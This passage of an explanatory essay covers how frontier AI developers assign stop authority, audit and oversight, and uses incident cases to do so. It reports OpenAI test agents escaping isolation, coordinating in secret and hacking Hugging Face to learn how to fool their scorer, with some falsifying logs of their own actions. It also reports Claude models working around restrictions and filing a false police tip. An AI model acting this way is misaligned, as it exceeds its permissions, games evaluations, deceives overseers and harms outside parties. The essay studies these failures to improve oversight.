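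A company can at least learn from more than its disasters. Its auditor could pick 20 past decisions at random, most of which will have ended well, and check whether the safety officer took part, what information reached the person who decided, and who had to prove what. If the safety officer was absent from 15 of them, the board has reason to act before an accident happens.

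## How do developers of frontier AI divide these roles?

An AI model can do harm long before any customer uses it. Companies that build the most capable models, known as *frontier* models, train each one for months, test it, and let their own staff use it, often as *agents* that write and run code unattended. Someone must therefore be able to stop a training run, a test or an internal agent, as well as a release.

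The operators at such a company are the engineers who launch and monitor these runs and the on-call staff who respond to alarms. The supervisors are the research and product managers, up to the chief executive, who need the next model finished. The safety officer may be an executive or a committee, or the company may not have assigned the role to anyone. One test can involve thousands of agents, so software does most of the monitoring. The on-call engineer depends on that software to raise an alarm, much as a remote assistant depends on the machine to signal that it needs help.

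Outsiders know about these arrangements mainly from *safety frameworks*, in which companies describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, staff write a report every three to six months on the risks of the company's models. The chief executive and an executive called the *Responsible Scaling Officer* then decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models. After the two executives approve the report, it normally goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors.

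The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. This is a lot of responsibility for one person. In the delivery company, the equivalent would be a safety officer who helped write the dispatch rules, signed the dispatch order and heard complaints about it. Anthropic reduces the problem by letting staff complain anonymously to someone else, including an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Both executives must approve, which implies that either can refuse, but the procedure does not specify what happens if they disagree. The policy's governance section also does not specify who can dismiss the officer.

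Anthropic's board and the trust must approve a report themselves if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar dangers. This extra check is sensible because competition makes that argument especially tempting.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, whatever its rivals did, if it could not make its models safe enough. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept some conditional commitments, such as delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

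Anthropic may be right about its competitors, but the change weakens the position of anyone inside the company who objects. Objectors could argue under the old policy that the rules required a pause, but now they will usually have to persuade the chief executive that a pause is wise.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders from different parts of the company, assesses what new models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. It makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can also decide without it, so it has less formal power than Anthropic's officer. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the leaders' decisions.

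Google DeepMind's framework mentions only "appropriate corporate governance bodies". In an April 2025 blog post, the company described a council on advanced AI led by its co-founder Shane Legg and a wider safety council that the chief operating officer co-chairs. According to the post, the councils review and advise. Legg and the chief operating officer also have a stake in the company's output, so the councils look more like a forum for managers than a separate safety office.

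Microsoft's framework delegates decisions about risk to senior executives, which resembles Britain's system of military duty holders. It also mentions a Chief Responsible AI Officer without clearly defining the job. The framework is subject to the company's internal audit.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies with practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Each framework was scored on 65 weighted criteria, where 0% meant that it did not mention the practice and 100% that it met the highest standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency. The median company scored 18% overall, and Anthropic scored highest, with 34%.

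The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee that oversees risk. The table gives the governance scores of the four developers described above.

| Developer | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
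| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |
| Median of all 12 | 0% | 10% or less | 0% | 20% |

Each of the first three developers does best on a different check. A company that copied the best governance practices among the 12 companies would score 75%, and banks have had risk officers and audit departments for decades, so the low scores can't all be due to AI being new.

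Stelling and colleagues read only the published frameworks, so a company that has strong internal checks but writes little about them would score badly. They also scored whether a practice was present, not whether it worked. They could not tell whether Anthropic's officer challenges decisions or is one of the decision-makers. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the current one. SaferAI, the research group behind the study, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second for governance.

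The wording of a framework still matters, because a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The law is meant to make companies keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to make weaker ones. Many frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

Outsiders cannot easily find out who at a frontier AI developer would order a pause. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct how a typical developer controls the AI agents that write its code. The documents described technical controls, such as access limits, in some detail, but did not identify who had the authority to pause or restrict the agents or who was responsible for reporting incidents. One named role could widen the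 use of a model before an audit, but no corresponding role could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these jobs privately. If so, the companies could publish the job titles with little downside.

### The EU code and the case for internal audit

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its eighth commitment covers four responsibilities: overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing *assurance*, or checking whether the whole process is adequate. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run the research or product development that could create the risks. This comes close to requiring a separate safety officer, although the commitment does not give that executive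 stop authority.

The results of the assurance work must go to the board or an equivalent body. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out that companies can choose who does this work, and propose internal auditors who report to the board. Developers already pay outsiders to test particular models and security controls, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks whether the company as a whole follows its framework or whether its escalation procedures work.

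An audit can examine the model, the technical systems around it, or the company's decision-making. Auditing a model can detect a dangerous ability directly, but it needs scarce experts and the results soon go out of date. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay useful for longer because reporting lines change less often than models do. For example, an auditor could check a random sample of past decisions, including how staff handled old alarms.

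AI companies are hard to audit, however. Auditors need access to logs, code and unreleased models, and each person with access gives spies another way to steal secrets. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors see the most sensitive material only in a secure room, and combining a permanent head of audit with outside specialists. They also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. Auditors may also struggle to stay independent when they work for a fast-growing company still run by its founders. The evidence from other industries that internal audit reduces risk is weak, but it is one of the few checks in which someone would look for an alarm that nobody passed on.

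### Who knew about OpenAI's agents before the break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them instead communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report lets readers reconstruct who knew what.

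| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no action to stop the agents |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alarm to agents in a cybersecurity test and found a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server | They took the server offline and rebuilt it with tighter limits |
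| 7 July | Leaders of incident response had not grasped that the agents were communicating | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, whose own staff detected an intruder | Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
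| 25 July | OpenAI was still investigating | It stopped all training and use of the research model most involved |

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders had an alarm and a correct explanation of its source. The on-call staff judged that the test could continue. They evidently had a say in that decision, so the main problem was not a lack of power to stop the test. The leaders who dealt with the next alarm did not know an important fact that their colleagues had already discovered. Much the same happened at Cruise, where the paralegal who wrote to the regulator did not know what the engineers had worked out overnight.

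OpenAI's safety committees had little chance to help at this stage. The research model was never meant for release, so a release decision would not have caught the problem. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse any decision, but someone has to tell it about the decision first. OpenAI's public statement (2026) describes regular briefings for the committee on the controls the company introduced afterwards. Neither account mentions a warning to the committee before 20 July.

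OpenAI accepts that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also stresses that the agents ran without the safeguards that customers' models have. In its later tests, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the computers they were running on. But developers deliberately remove such safeguards in this kind of test, so the people monitoring the agents matter more than usual.

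### OpenAI's new rule for alarms

OpenAI has expanded its use of software that reads the agents' written reasoning and checks their actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This expectation may be the most useful change because staff now have to justify continuing after an alarm, whereas on 27 June the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it.

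OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alarm, similar to the timer in a rocket's autonomous termination system. This would protect against an engineer sleeping through the alarm, but not against one who wrongly decides that it is harmless.

An hour in total for notification and judgement could be fast enough for an incident like the one in July. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of the first message, but the break-in came more than two days later. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, although the company chose both the monitor and the incident to test it on, and already knew what to look for.

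OpenAI also plans to clarify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. This should have been clear before the tests began. The plan does at least treat restarting as a separate decision, which would have helped on 7 July.

Hugging Face also improved its alarms and now aims to page someone within minutes of a serious warning on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

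### What outside investigators could examine

Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They took no payment and received over a thousand complete transcripts. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their published account, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. The outsiders could therefore explain fairly well why the agents attacked, but not why OpenAI staff let the test continue in June.

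If the NTSB had examined only the car's software after the Uber crash, it would have missed the lack of a safety department and the unwatched recordings. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These investigations could take weeks or months and would require deep access. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for giving them early access and wrote that they could describe every important redaction they found. The limits on the scope of their work were probably a bigger problem than the redactions.

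### Two months to discover a false police tip

Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. On 9 October 2026, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of the smaller Claude models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

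The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to press reports. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic is right that the harm was small. The two months it took to notice the action are more worrying, because an operator cannot stop what nobody has noticed. Suspending internet access is a better remedy than asking staff to watch more closely, because it does not depend on anyone noticing. However, it will make some tests of how agents behave on real websites less realistic.

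### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026, it published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR, which had seen some non-public material, concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

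In October, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

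This is a strong argument for giving reviewers access to private material, because someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view. Anthropic also deserves some credit for showing METR evidence that weakened its own case. If METR is right, the risk could rise as the models improve, even if nobody at Anthropic becomes more careless.

Anthropic's policy gives reviewers several of the protections that the Gujarat experiment suggests are useful. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer, and reviewers may have no financial interest in the company. They can publish anything except confidential details. But the policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers models above a high threshold for automating AI research and omits important information. The trust can request one at other times. Even then, the two executives may approve the report before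 the reviewers finish, and a critical review does not give the reviewers authority to stop a release. METR can still embarrass Anthropic, which may matter a good deal to a company that markets itself on safety.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

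The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at American reactors since the late 1970s. They see the plant every day but do not work for its owner. The NRC limits how long each inspector may stay at one site, because inspectors who spend years with the same crew can start to think like them. An evaluator stationed at OpenAI in the same way in June could have asked why a test was still running after an alarm. That would have helped only if the evaluator heard about the alarm and knew enough about AI agents to worry. Governments may struggle to hire people with that knowledge at public salaries.

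### A delay that the chief executive chose

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

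Stopping before an accident is unusual in the cases described so far, and it probably costs Anthropic a good deal of money. It is less clear how much the delay will improve safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI may advance, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Their estimate covers timing, not what Anthropic achieves with the extra weeks.

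The decision also shows that stop authority lies with Amodei, who is responsible for the company's output and could use the same power to end the delay early. At Cruise, two executives in a similar position had the power to ground the fleet, and they kept the cars running. When stopping depends on the chief executive's judgement, the level of caution depends on who has the job. The board could make the delay harder to end early by requiring agreement from the Responsible Scaling Officer, or preferably the trust, before training starts.

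Microsoft is trying to build some of the control into its models. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

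A model that followed such a code would have stopped at the restrictions that OpenAI's agents and Claude worked around. The code would also make stop authority more effective, because a person's order to halt is useful only if the system obeys it. But when OpenAI's agents carried on after 27 June, nobody had ordered them to stop, so companies still need to decide who gives that order.

### Can one AI model check another?

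Developers increasingly use AI models to check the work of other models, which produce far more than people can read. Automated checking can work very well. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. It is harder to know whether a model will notice the mistakes that another model tends to make.

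Ghanem turns the test with planted faults into a ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted flaws that it misses

Suppose one model writes the delivery vans' software and another checks it. The checker misses 20% of the flaws that engineers plant, but 60% of those that the first model introduced, a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two models' failures were unrelated. The planted flaws need to be about as hard to find as the first model's own, or the ratio will partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

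Ghanem cites several reasons to expect ratios above 1. Models that judge written answers tend to favour their own. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable, so better checkers may not solve the problem. Two studies from 2026 also found that AI coding agents often fail in the same places when they write separate versions of a program.

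Models from different companies can share blind spots, so a different kind of check is safer than a second model. The alarms at OpenAI on 27 June and 19 July came from a cybersecurity tool that detected unusual activity, which did not depend on another model recognising bad reasoning. Adding a person does not guarantee independence either. Someone who reads the model's verdict before the evidence is no more independent than the second nurse who has already heard the dose read out.

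An independent checker still needs the right standard. If one model writes the vans' software and also sets the test criteria, it could design and test for a gap of only half a metre around a cyclist, then approve its own work. A second model given the same standard would approve it too. Ghanem therefore wants people to keep control of the *specification*, which states what the system is supposed to do, as well as the power to halt the system and responsibility for the result. For the vans, an engineer would set the distance at a metre and a half, and no model involved in the work could change it.

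The July incident suggests that developers must also protect the evidence. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though on a small scale. The agents seemed to be trying to deceive the scorer, not the staff, but those transcripts would also have misled a safety officer who read them. Developers should therefore keep the scoring rules and the logs on systems that the agents under test cannot reach.
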